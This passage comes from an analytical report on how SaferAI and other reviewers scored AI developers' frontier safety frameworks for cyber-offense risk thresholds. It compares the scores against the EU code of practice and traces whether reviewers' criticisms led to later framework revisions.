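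This criterion has little effect on the overall scores. Under SaferAI's published weights, it makes up about 2.2% of the total (45% of 30% of 65% of 25%), so OpenAI's 25-point lead on it accounts for only about half a point of the 13-point gap between the two companies.

Anthropic also scored 50% on this criterion, twice Google DeepMind's score, although the version of its framework that SaferAI reviewed had no cyber threshold. On cyber offense alone, Anthropic could hardly have earned more than the 10% that SaferAI gives for barely acknowledging a subject. Its thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research presumably raised its score.

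SaferAI called Anthropic "particularly weak" at explaining why it had prioritized some risks over others, and gave cyber operations as its example. But Anthropic scored 25% for justifying why it left out some risks, and only OpenAI and G42 scored as high or higher.

### A rough check against the EU code

SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the EU code of practice, but the study does not test frameworks against the code. METR prints the code's wording beside each company's, so readers can roughly compare them. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including cyber offense, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached.

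Anthropic's 2025 policy would have failed this test because it had no cyber tier. The company's compliance framework has tiers, but their link to thresholds is unclear. Google DeepMind had a tier, but probably no one could measure "sufficient uplift".

OpenAI came closest, but it has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, which is equivalent to the top cyber tier in its compliance document. OpenAI therefore no longer appears to have a cyber tier that its best models have not reached.

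### What a score for written rules leaves out

SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. It acknowledges that a company may do more or less than it promises, and that a company can score well even if its threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

Anthropic did more than it had promised when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. This was one of the strictest cyber safeguards any developer had applied, but it would add nothing to a score for written rules. Excluding it from such a score is reasonable because Anthropic could have ended the restriction at any time. Still, the score would badly understate how much Anthropic was doing about cyber misuse in April 2026.

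SaferAI gave Meta's 2025 framework 75%, the highest score, for describing the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, including large-scale automated fraud. It also gave the framework 50% for Meta's promise to stop development, a score no company beat, even though it criticized the "uniquely enable" condition, which meant the promise might never take effect.

Companies outside the leading five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. G42, which came third, may be one example. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is another reason for caution about G42's score.

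The institute's index avoids some of these problems by considering tests, incidents and company conduct, but it depends mostly on public information. The institute says it cannot assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Its summary advises Meta to make its thresholds measurable, although Meta had published numerical cyber tests in April 2026. That advice may be fair for Meta's other risks, but it misleads readers about the cyber section.

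Both recent editions also stopped taking evidence just before important evidence appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers evidence up to 8 November, five days before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, before Meta applied its cyber threshold to Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so its grades cannot reflect how either company's rule worked in those cases.

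### Replies and revisions

Developers have defended some of the features reviewers criticize. In the framework METR quotes, Microsoft argues that thresholds without numbers "offer important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made a similar argument for its 2026 rewrite.

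These are reasons to avoid a rigid numerical threshold or a duty to stop unilaterally, but they do not address SaferAI's more basic complaint that Anthropic had not explained why cyber offense was a lower priority.

Some later revisions do match what critics had asked for.

| Criticism | What the company later did | Evidence that the criticism caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, 2023: OpenAI's Critical level should not require exploits in "all" software | OpenAI changed "all" to "many" critical systems in April 2025 | A close match in wording |
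| Anderson-Samways and colleagues, 2024: cyber misuse needs its own threshold | Anthropic gave cyber operations a separate entry in October 2024, but no threshold | Weak: Anthropic had planned separate work on cyber threats since 2023 |
| SaferAI: "uniquely enable" ties Meta's threshold to what other models can do | Meta changed the test to "substantially contribute" in April 2026 | The timing fits, but Meta was also preparing new models |
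| SaferAI: Google DeepMind's merged cyber level is less precise | Google kept the cyber definition in April 2026 and added a lower level for other risks | None for cyber |
| SaferAI: Anthropic did not justify giving cyber operations a lower priority | Anthropic removed cyber operations in February 2026 without giving a reason | None |

OpenAI's change is the most likely case of a reviewer influencing a cyber provision, because it altered the word Mowshowitz had objected to. But a definition that required exploits in all software was so obviously hard to meet that OpenAI's staff could have noticed the problem themselves. None of these cases establishes that a reviewer changed a cyber provision. The link between SB 53 and Anthropic's cyber tiers is much clearer, because Anthropic published the framework containing them to comply with that law.
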